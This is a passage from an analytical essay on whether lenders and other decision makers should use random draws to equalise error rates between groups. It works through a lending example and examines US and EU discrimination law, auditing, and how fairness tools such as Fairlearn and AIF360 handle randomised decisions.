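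By ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so Hellman's measure gives grounds for suspicion. In the lending example, both error rates are 20% in A and 30% in B, so the ratio is 1 in each group before the bank changes anything. Her argument therefore supports ProPublica's concern but doesn't justify the bank's random draw.

David Gray Grant offered more direct support in 2023, arguing that a revised version of equalized odds is a requirement of procedural fairness and avoids several objections to the standard version. Even if he is right, it takes a further argument to show that a decision maker should meet the requirement by making random mistakes about the better-predicted group.

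### Refusal by every lender

Another argument for randomising doesn't depend on equal error rates. If every bank uses the same model, a good borrower wrongly rated a bad risk can't get a loan anywhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem unless it shuts the same person out of a wide range of opportunities. Randomising decisions is one remedy, because someone turned down once may be accepted elsewhere. In 2024 Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson argued that decision makers who use machine learning to allocate scarce resources should often randomise.

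This is a good reason for some lotteries, but it gives little support to the one that equalises error rates. Suppose five banks use the model in the lending example, each equalises error rates with its own draws, and everybody applies to all five. A repayer in group A whom the model rejects has a one-in-six chance of a loan at each bank, and so a 60% chance of at least one. A repayer in group B whom the model rejects has no chance at any of them, because the banks don't use a draw for group B.

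| Applicants who get at least one loan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers, one bank | 70% | 70% |
| Repayers, five banks | 92% | 70% |
| Defaulters, one bank | 30% | 30% |
| Defaulters, five banks | 68% | 30% |

The draws help people in the group that the model already predicted better, while every bank still refuses the same 120 good borrowers in B. Each bank satisfies equalized odds in expectation, but the true positive rates across the market differ by 22 percentage points between the groups. This is a clear example of what Narayanan (2025) warns about in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, that the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

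A lottery meant to prevent exclusion would have to include group B. If each of the five banks also approved a random sixth of the B applicants the model rejects, about 72 of the 120 excluded repayers would get at least one loan, but so would about 251 of the 420 rejected defaulters. Banks could avoid some of these bad loans by using different models from one another, so that a good borrower misjudged by one bank has a real chance of approval at another.

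## How discrimination law treats randomised decisions

None of the American or European laws discussed here requires equalized odds, either from a fixed rule or in expectation. If groups A and B in the lending example are races or sexes, American credit law forbids the bank's random draw, mainly because it gives people different chances based on their group. A fixed rule with a separate threshold for each group has the same defect.

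### What discrimination laws measure

United States law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without adequate justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required diplomas and aptitude tests, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

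A disparate impact claim usually starts with selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get the job. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines don't cover loans, but the lending example shows how much this measure differs from equalized odds.

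| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | B's rate divided by A's | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 56% | 46% | 0.82 | No |
| Random draw | 54% | 46% | 0.85 | In expectation |
| Perfect predictions | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | Yes |

The original model passes the four-fifths test but violates equalized odds, while a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds but fails the four-fifths test. An employer with perfect predictions could still defend them as job-related and necessary for its business. Courts also consider statistical significance, and often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the model's 10-point gap is about 4.5 standard deviations, and the random draw only reduces this to 3.6.

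Both tests use the decisions an employer actually made, so the result depends on a lottery's realised rates rather than its expected ones. This makes little difference in the lending example, where B's ratio would fall below 0.8 in fewer than one batch in 500.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, also relies on selection rates. Employers that use automated hiring tools must publish the results of a yearly independent audit. The auditor compares sexes, races and combinations of the two by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor doesn't need to know who would have done the job well.

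The Uniform Guidelines come closer to equalized odds in a less well-known passage on test fairness. Under this passage, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower than another without a matching difference in job performance. But the passage is mainly about when employers should investigate, and it doesn't require equal error rates.

### Odds that depend on group

American lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction".

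The bank's draw breaks this rule. The model accepts about 93 applicants in A who then lose the draw, and each could complain that the bank would have approved her if she had belonged to B. The 540 applicants the model rejects in B also have a complaint, because rejected applicants in A still have a one-in-six chance of approval.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) confirms that age is the only protected characteristic lenders may use as a variable in a credit scoring system. The system must still treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. A random draw would fail this condition whichever group was older, because each group contains applicants with worse odds than their counterparts in the other group.

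Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed a for-profit lender to make race or sex a condition of eligibility for a credit programme that served a disadvantaged group. This exception would hardly have helped the bank, because it let lenders offer extra credit to a group, and the random draw gives group B no extra loans.

Congress set a more specific rule for hiring in 1991, when it banned race-norming. The US Employment Service had been reporting people's test results as percentiles within their own racial group. The ban, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This appears to cover all the methods above that need a person's group at the time of the decision. Separate thresholds are different cutoffs, reversing a random sixth of a model's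 answers alters the results, and Pleiss and colleagues' method adjusts scores by replacing some people's with their group's base rate. An employer might still argue that a model that ranks résumés is not an "employment related test".

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had tested firefighters for promotion, then thrown out the results because no black candidate had scored high enough for the vacant posts. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the successful candidates. The city could have justified it only with strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The bank's draw also overrides finished results because of group membership. A gap in error rates would be a weak justification, since it isn't the usual legal measure of disparate impact.

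*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for applicants of some races is a disadvantage for others. The ruling allows only a few racial classifications, such as those that remedy specific, identified violations of the law. A court would almost certainly violate the Constitution if it randomly relabelled COMPAS scores by race to equalise error rates. The constitutional part of the ruling doesn't bind a private bank, but a federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 1981, prohibits intentional racial discrimination in private contracts. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of evidence when they sue an employer under Title VII.

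Judges have been more tolerant of the use of group membership when it makes predictions more accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing courts to use COMPAS scores that take account of sex, partly because doing so made the scores more accurate. The bank's draw uses group membership to make its decisions about group A less accurate.

### Arguments for using group information

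Jason Bent argued in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that the law can allow race-aware fairness methods. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 let employers adopt voluntary plans to correct a clear racial or gender imbalance in their workforce, provided the plans don't needlessly harm other workers. Bent wrote before the Harvard ruling, which didn't overrule those cases. Even if they remain good law, they offer little support for the draw, because it harms good borrowers in A without getting anyone in B a loan.

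In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that taking account of race when building a model is not always a racial preference. If a developer notices that a model predicts badly for one group, and then collects better data or drops a misleading feature, Kim sees this as removing a flaw, which favours nobody. *Ricci* supports her to some extent, since the Court allowed employers to consider race while designing a test, before anybody takes it, to give everyone a fair opportunity. Her argument would protect a bank that worked to improve its predictions for B, but it is much harder to extend to a bank that gives individual applicants different odds after the model has assessed them.

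Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts might treat many fairness methods as illegal racial classifications. They saw a firmer legal basis for these methods in cases on public contracts, which let a government favour minority-owned firms if it documents its own part in past discrimination and fits the remedy to the harm. A bank that followed this approach would have to estimate how much of the gap in error rates came from its own discrimination, whereas equalized odds requires it to close the whole gap, whatever the cause.

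A lottery over trained classifiers avoids the most obvious legal problem, because the bank needs people's groups only during training, and applicants with the same features then have the same odds whatever their group. But Regulation B also prohibits neutral-looking criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic, if the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A refused applicant from A could argue that penalties meant to raise the approval rate for repayers in B fit this description. The bank could reply that it wanted equal accuracy, not an advantage for either group. *Ricci* and the Harvard case don't settle the question. The bank may also lack the data it needs for training, because Regulation B restricts what lenders may ask about race and sex. Lenders may collect this data to test their own compliance, but may not then use it to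 evaluate applicants.

### What the bank could write in a refusal letter

Lenders must also give reasons for refusing credit, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if their connection with repayment isn't obvious. The official example is the age of the applicant's car.

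The bank in the lending example refuses 460 applicants in group A. The model rejected about 367 of them and the draw did not change that decision, so the bank can name the features that counted against them. The model approved the remaining 93, but the draw reversed the decision, so telling them that their credit history was too short would be false. The CFPB has a similar rule for lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If an applicant passes the score but fails the human assessment, the reasons must come from the human assessment.

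An honest letter to one of the 93 might therefore read, "You met our credit standards, but we did not select you in a random draw." It is unclear whether this would satisfy the regulation. The example of the car suggests that a lender may give an odd reason as long as it is true. But a draw is not a fact about the applicant, and a regulator could treat the sentence as only a reference to the bank's internal policy.

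The letter also omits that the applicant had to go through the draw only because she belonged to group A. Lenders may not omit a principal reason, so the lender would have to admit discrimination in a complete letter.

A fixed rule can be even harder to explain. The rule described earlier, which matches B's error rates without a draw, refuses applicants who score from 70 to 79 and approves those who score from 50 to 69. One method the CFPB recommends for choosing which reasons to give is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. An applicant with a score of 75 is refused because her score is too high, and she may not have fallen below those people on any factor.

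Lenders must give specific reasons even when their decisions are based on complex algorithms, as the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but it has not changed the underlying rule on refusal notices.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department dropped the doctrine from its rules on federally funded programmes that December. The CFPB removed it from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. For almost fifty years, Regulation B had described Congress as intending an "effects test" to apply to credit. Under the new text, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this test.

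Other agencies have made similar changes. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

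The four-fifths test may be withdrawn next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the test.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so people can still sue over disparate impact. The text of Title VII provides for these claims, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows them too. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, describes other routes. Courts may reject the CFPB's reading of the credit statute, and a pending suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a federal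 court to vacate the new rule. State laws may also allow disparate impact claims over car loans and credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act doesn't normally cover. In hiring, a federal court in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants aged 40 and over could pursue a joint claim that screening software from Workday had a disparate impact on them.

The retreat from the effects test weakens one legal reason for the bank to care about unequal results, but leaves the ban on using race or sex in place. Even before the retreat, the test would have given the random draw little support. It allowed a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative could meet that need equally well. The draw makes the bank's decisions less accurate overall and doesn't change its decisions about group B.

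### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have regulated discrimination by algorithms directly, by requiring users of AI systems to take steps to prevent it. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a narrower replacement in May, before the original act had taken effect.

The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers lending, hiring, housing and several other fields. It sets no standard for error rates or selection rates. A lender must tell people that it uses an automated system and, within 30 days of a refusal, describe the system's role in it. Complying with the act is no defence against a claim under the state's discrimination laws.

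Refused applicants can also ask for a human review, which the lender must provide if commercially reasonable. Such reviews could undo the draw, because the reviewer has to consider the available evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. Suppose all 93 applicants who passed the model but lost the draw ask for a review, and the reviewers approve them because their files look good. If no other decisions change, A's true positive rate rises from 70% to 83% and its false positive rate from 30% to 33%, so the bank no longer satisfies equalized odds.

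The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, a legal challenge by x.AI could still have delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In October, the state's draft rules kept the January date. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses had received only a non-binding promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

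California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only to systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement. Businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human, and either option could make error rates unequal in the same way as Colorado's reviews.

### The European Union

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive covers services such as loans and sets no numerical threshold, so a court could treat B's higher error rates as evidence against the original model. The draw would still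 be illegal, because giving people different odds on account of their ethnic origin is direct discrimination.

Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, even with good statistics. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because their risks differed. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption that had allowed this.

EU law permits positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The Court has let public employers prefer the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, provided they consider each candidate's personal situation. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. The bank's draw takes no account of anyone's personal situation and compensates nobody in group B.

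Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusals of credit. A bank may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the bank relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Such decisions may not use data on ethnic origin unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Sex is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a draw based on sex would avoid this restriction, but not the ban on direct discrimination.

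Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. The Court of Justice explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula was not enough. One suitable explanation is how far different personal data would have changed the result. For someone in group A who passed the model and lost the draw, this would be embarrassing for the bank, because a higher income might have made no difference while membership of group B would have secured the loan.

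The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must check the training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them. They must also document how accurate the system is for the specific groups the bank intends to use it on. A developer might therefore have to record that the model is less accurate for B, but the act doesn't require equal error rates or set a tolerance. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

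As enacted, Article 10 of the act also lets developers process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A lottery over trained classifiers can meet this condition, but a bank whose draw depends on each applicant's ethnic origin would have to keep collecting that information indefinitely.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for credit scoring and similar uses to 2 December 2027.

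### Lotteries that the law accepts

Outside lending and hiring, the law accepts many lotteries. Since 1968, American federal courts have had to choose jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the Supreme Court said that an individual jury need not mirror the community. Similarly, probabilistic equalized odds requires groups to have equal error rates in expectation, but allows the realised rates to differ.

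But officials may not correct a jury lottery by adjusting the odds for each race. A federal court district in Michigan once removed about one in five non-black people at random from its pool of potential jurors, so that black people's share of the pool would match their share of the population. In *United States v. Ovalle* (1998), a federal appeals court held that this violated both the jury statute and the Constitution. The bank's draw closely resembles this procedure, because it turns away a random sixth of A's accepted applicants to bring A into line with B.

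Legislatures can authorise unequal odds on other grounds. The American diversity visa programme offers up to 55,000 immigrant visas a year by lottery to people from countries with few recent immigrants, so a person's chance depends on nationality. Congress wrote this into the statute, which also requires a random order. In 2011, a programming error picked about 90% of the winners from the first two days of the application period, so the State Department annulled the results, and a federal court refused to restore them. In 2026, the government switched the lottery for H-1B visas, which go to skilled workers, from equal odds to a weighted draw that favours better-paid jobs.

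School lotteries have their own rules. England's School Admissions Code lets oversubscribed schools allocate places at random, but somebody independent of the school must supervise the draw, and the school must hold a new one each time it offers a place from the waiting list. American charter schools with certain federal grants must hold a lottery if they have too many applicants, and may give disadvantaged pupils better odds if state law permits. The law again treats race differently, and in 2007 the US Supreme Court struck down Seattle's use of it to break ties for places at popular high schools.

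Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky surveyed legal lotteries in *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor* (2015). These lotteries typically distribute a scarce benefit, or a burden such as jury service, among people the rules treat as eligible. The bank's draw differs because the bank has no shortage of loans and uses the draw to override its own assessment of who is eligible.

Adam Samaha discussed a related puzzle in *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009). Courts routinely assign cases to judges at random, even though the choice of judge can affect the result. Yet a judge may not decide a case by tossing a coin. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge in 2007, partly for using a coin toss to settle which parent would have a child at Christmas.

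Choosing at random among trained classifiers is like assigning a case to a random judge, while reversing a random sixth of a model's answers is like deciding the case by coin toss. A bank that picks a classifier at random can at least tell a refused applicant which features led to her refusal under that classifier.

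## Which version a rule should require

A regulator who wanted the bank in the lending example to treat groups A and B more equally could choose from four requirements.

| Requirement | What the bank must do | Effect in the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality in expectation | Match both error rates, using random draws if necessary | Decisions about A get worse, and those about B stay the same |
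| Fixed rule within a tolerance | Keep gaps below a stated size without draws | None at 10 points, but at 9 the bank must approve or refuse everybody |
| Equal true positive rates | Approve the same share of repayers in each group | Separate thresholds, with unequal false positive rates |
| Duty to improve | Work to predict better for B, with no parity target | None at first |

### Who pays for poor predictions

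Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender may not find it worthwhile to learn to predict who in a small group will repay, so good borrowers in that group go without loans. They argue that equalized odds shifts this "burden of uncertainty" to the lender, who, unlike the borrowers, can invest in a better model.

The lending example supports the claim about investment. The table shows how many wrong decisions the bank would avoid if it could predict as well for B as it does for A, counting both kinds of mistake equally.

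| | No fairness requirement | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| B has 1,000 applicants | 100 | 200 |
| B has 100 applicants | 10 | 110 |

Under equalized odds, the bank also recovers the accuracy it gave up in group A, so the reward stays large even when group B is small.

But group B still bears the original loss, because the bank refuses 120 of its good borrowers with or without the draw. Equalized odds adds a further loss, shared by the bank and good borrowers in A, 60 more of whom go without loans. Equal opportunity comes closer to what Hardt and colleagues describe, provided the bank meets it by lowering B's threshold. More of B's good borrowers then get loans, and the bank bears much of the cost of the extra defaults.

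The bank could also avoid these extra mistakes without improving its predictions. If B has only 100 applicants, matching B's error rates causes 100 extra mistakes in A, so the bank would gain from having no applicants from B. It might close a branch or advertise elsewhere, which a regulator would find harder to prove than unequal error rates. Equalized odds also removes the bank's reason to improve its predictions for A. Halving A's error rates would prevent 100 mistakes without the requirement but none with it, because A's error rates would still have to match B's.

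The incentive can disappear for the cautious lender described earlier, which would respond to equalized odds by refusing everybody. Better predictions for B alone would not change its decision, because the shared error rates can't be better than A's. At A's rates, the lender would approve only four repayers for every defaulter, and it needs about 4.6 to break even. It would have to improve its predictions for A as well before it could lend profitably.

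The incentive argument therefore works best for a decision maker that can't choose its applicants and already has a fairly good model. Many public agencies can't choose their applicants, but they may suffer less from their mistakes than a bank does.

### Arguments for and against each requirement

Almost any useful model can achieve equal error rates in expectation if its decisions can be randomised. Tang and Zhang warn that if no fixed rule can be fair but developers deploy one as fair anyway, people will easily overlook the remaining bias. A regulator who allows random draws can require exact equality without creating this problem.

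The main objection is levelling down, since the draw makes decisions about A worse without helping B. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) adds that the people who lose are chosen at random, not because their cases are the most uncertain.

Hardt and colleagues say that decision makers should use their adjustment only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. That advice counts against defending the draw as a way to push banks to improve their models. A bank that can improve its model should do so before drawing lots, and the draw gives no useful incentive to a bank that can't. A regulator could keep the draw as a penalty for banks that miss a deadline, but a fine would give them a similar incentive without turning away good borrowers in A.

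A fixed rule that keeps the gap in error rates within a tolerance is easier to check, because it gives the same answer to the same application. The tolerance is hard to choose, because the regulator may not know how small a gap the bank can achieve. With detailed data, the bank might meet a strict limit only by refusing some applicants in A while approving others in A with lower scores. The regulator could forbid this and ask the bank to show the smallest gap it can reach with ordinary thresholds. It could then set the limit there and lower it as predictions improve.

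Requiring equal true positive rates protects borrowers who would repay, who have the clearest complaint. Suppose a lower threshold for B would approve 80% of its repayers and 45% of its defaulters. The bank would then lend to 40 more repayers in B, and nobody in A would lose a loan. The bank would also make 90 more loans that end in default, which can harm the borrowers as well as the bank.

This requirement doesn't specify which group's rate must change. If a higher threshold for A would approve 70% of its repayers and 13% of its defaulters, the bank would make fewer mistakes by raising A's threshold than by lowering B's. Raising A's threshold would turn away 60 more repayers in A without helping anyone in B. A regulator could prevent this by forbidding the bank from lowering any group's true positive rate. It could also cap false positive rates, though a strict cap might make equality impossible.

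In theory, equalising true positive rates requires no random draw if the score is finely graded, but software may still use one. In a worked example with hospital data, Fairlearn equalises these rates between women and men, and gives women who score between 0.096 and 0.110 a positive prediction 37% of the time. The draw is necessary because any sample contains a limited number of distinct scores, so fixed thresholds rarely make the rates exactly equal. Allowing a small difference between the rates can remove the need for a draw, and Fairlearn added a tolerance setting for this requirement in version 0.13.0.

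Pleiss and colleagues favour a duty to improve predictions as the remedy for COMPAS. This duty addresses the cause of the gap without deliberately making anyone's decisions worse. The main risk is delay, since a bank could commission a study every year and never change a decision. A regulator can respond by setting deadlines and publishing each group's error rates. But if B's applicants really are harder to predict, B's good borrowers will have worse odds of getting a loan indefinitely, even if the bank is diligent.

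Random decisions could help the bank fulfil this duty. In practice, a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so it can't learn which refusals were mistakes. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, discuss a similar problem in teaching software. A model trained on large groups of students may work poorly for a single class, and designers can correct this by sometimes deviating from its recommendations at random and tracking the results.

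If the bank lent to a random 50 of the 540 applicants it rejects in B, it could expect about 11 to repay and 39 to default. This would be expensive but would provide data about the people the model misclassifies. The draw that equalises error rates provides such data only about A, for which the model's predictions are already better.

### Auditing the chances and the results

An auditor can calculate a randomised rule's expected error rates from the stated chances of approval, so the result doesn't depend on how the random draws turn out.

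Standard software reports the necessary probabilities. When Fairlearn equalises both error rates across racial groups in the hospital data, it prints each group's two thresholds, the probability of using each one and the probability of ignoring the score. It ignores the scores of 7.1% of white patients and 44.5% of Asian patients, the group with the highest ROC curve. Asian patients whose scores are ignored receive a positive prediction 51.1% of the time. AIF360 stores the probability that its version of Pleiss and colleagues' method will replace a person's score with the group's base rate.

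The auditor can also count the actual decisions, but this is a poor test of exact equality. Chance alone would push an honest bank over a 1-point limit in about three batches out of four, but over a 5-point limit in fewer than one batch in 100.

Counting is more useful for checking whether the bank uses its stated probabilities. If the bank secretly skipped the draw, A's true positive rate would be 80% instead of about 70%, far outside the range expected by chance. But if an official overturned the result for ten friends among the roughly 93 accepted applicants in A who lose the draw, the total would still look normal, because the number of losers has a standard deviation of about nine. To detect this kind of favouritism, the auditor needs evidence about each draw.

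### Proving that a draw was honest

Kroll and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result was improper. The official could also toss many coins in advance, then order the cases so that particular people get the results he wants.

Computers make cheating easier because an official can rerun a program until he likes the output. In the lending example, five particular applicants whom the model rejects in A have a one in 7,776 chance of all winning in the same batch. But according to Kroll and colleagues, a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. Publishing the program doesn't solve this, because a program run honestly would also give different results each time.

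Their solution begins by making the draw repeatable. A program can calculate all its random numbers from one starting number, called a seed, so anyone with the seed and the data can replay the draw. Fairlearn and AIF360 both let users set a seed, but a dishonest bank could try many seeds and keep its favourite. The bank must therefore also show that it couldn't choose the result. Kroll and colleagues' tools would allow the following procedure:

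1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes cryptographic commitments to its program, its approval probabilities and a secret random number. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, which hides its contents but lets people check later that nobody changed them.
2. After applications close, the bank commits to the applicants' data. An outside source then publishes a new random value.
3. The program combines this value, the secret number and a permanent identifier for each applicant, such as a social security number, into a number between 0 and 1. It approves the applicant if the number is below her stated chance.
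4. An auditor opens the commitments and repeats the calculation. The bank can also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that it followed the procedure without seeing its formula or the applicants' data.

The outside value stops the bank from choosing the results, and the secret number stops applicants from predicting them. Reordering the cases does not change the results, because each person's number depends on her identifier.

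The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes suitable random values. Some people distrust them because the National Security Agency influenced another of the institute's random-number standards, so a bank could combine several sources or hold a public draw with numbered balls. Fraud is a realistic concern. An employee of the association that ran one American lottery installed software on its computer and used information from it to buy winning tickets.

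Kroll and colleagues stress that such proofs show only that a decision maker followed its announced procedure, not that the procedure is good. The bank could prove that it ran the draw honestly and still give people different odds because of their race.

### Repeat applications and overrides

Tang and Zhang imagine a client with a score between the two thresholds who asks the bank to rerun the model until it approves him. If everyone did this, only the lower threshold would matter. The randomised rule would become a fixed one, which generally violates equalized odds.

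In one version of the lending example, a coin toss decides whether each of A's applicants faces a strict or a lax threshold. The table shows what would happen in that version if everyone who loses the toss used all the permitted attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Repayers approved in A | Defaulters approved in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 48.8% |
| No limit | 95% | 55% |

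Group B stays at 70% and 30%, because its applicants don't face a draw.

The bank can prevent this by giving each person one number and reusing it for a set period. An applicant whose finances improve would keep her number, but her higher score could raise her chance of approval above it. If the bank has no reliable identifier, it could use the locality-sensitive hash that Wu and colleagues propose, which usually gives the same number to an application after a small change. Kroll and colleagues also suggest letting applicants contribute a random number so they can trust the draw. The bank would have to keep each person's first number, or applicants could draw again by contributing a new one.

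The bank has a reason to ignore the draw, since following the model would prevent 100 mistakes. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* proves a related result for applicants who change their features in response to a published rule. Whenever a published randomised classifier is more accurate than every fixed one, the decision maker could do even better by using a different classifier from the one it published. With many decision makers, as in college admissions, each has little reason to keep randomising for the benefit of the whole market.

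A regulator could require officials to record every override and include the changed decisions in the error rates. Banning overrides completely would prevent staff from correcting mistakes, and some laws give applicants a right to human review. Where the law allows it, the reviewer could correct the applicant's data and run the rule again with her original random number, so that she does not get a second draw.

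### What public bodies and tool makers say

The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) tested several fairness methods on real income data and synthetic recruitment data. It called Hardt and colleagues' method "extremely effective" but had reservations because identical people could get different results and users could not choose to remove only part of the gap in error rates.

CDEI suggested a fixed rule for users who can't accept randomness. The rule changes only decisions based on uncertain predictions, giving the favourable outcome to these cases in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable outcome to those in the other group. CDEI considered this easy to understand and audit, but warned that it reduces accuracy more than some other methods.

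| | Gap, income | Accuracy, income | Gap, recruitment | Accuracy, recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.8 points | 85.3% | 13.3 points | 86.2% |
| Random thresholds | negligible | about 82% | negligible | about 83% |
| Fixed rule for uncertain cases | 7.9 points | 79.0% | 3.2 points | 84.1% |

The fixed rule would meet a 5-point tolerance on the recruitment data and lose less accuracy than the random thresholds. On the income data, it was worse on both measures. When CDEI used Pleiss and colleagues' method to try to equalise true positive rates, the gap fell from 12.8 points to 3.5 on the income data but rose from 13.3 to 24.5 on the recruitment data.

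Fairlearn's user guide warns that its method makes predictions at random and levels down the better-off group. It also says that separate thresholds might count as disparate treatment in the United States or direct discrimination in the European Union. The method can also give people some chance of a positive prediction whatever their features, which the guide calls unacceptable in some contexts. Cruz and Hardt have shown how to add a tolerance, but Fairlearn's new tolerance setting doesn't work with equalized odds, so CDEI's second reservation still applies to Fairlearn's users.

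AIF360's reference page for Pleiss and colleagues' method explains the probabilities and the seed but does not warn about random decisions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* notes that the adjustment requires access to protected attributes during deployment, and that this access may be unavailable or illegal.

### Which requirement suits which decision

Random draws are easiest to defend for scarce goods. If a school has 100 places, a pupil who loses a draw makes room for another, but refusing a loan to a good borrower in group A at random doesn't free up a loan for anyone else. Where the law forbids different odds for different groups, the school could use a lottery over trained classifiers instead.

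Draws also suit large numbers of decisions that do little lasting harm, such as which tax returns to check. With many decisions, the realised error rates will be close to the expected ones. Kroll and colleagues note that random checks also make it harder for tax evaders to plan. An employer that fills three posts a year has much less reason to use a draw, because its realised error rates could differ widely between groups for years.

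Equal true positive rates make sense when missing a deserving case is much worse than a false positive and the benefit isn't scarce. One example is screening for a treatable disease, if the follow-up test is cheap and safe. For decisions about jail, the equivalent is equal false positive rates, because people who would not reoffend have the strongest complaint if they are jailed.

A fixed rule within a tolerance suits decisions that must be consistent and easy to explain, when the groups' error rates are already close. Consumer credit can meet these conditions, provided the rule doesn't use group membership where the law forbids it.

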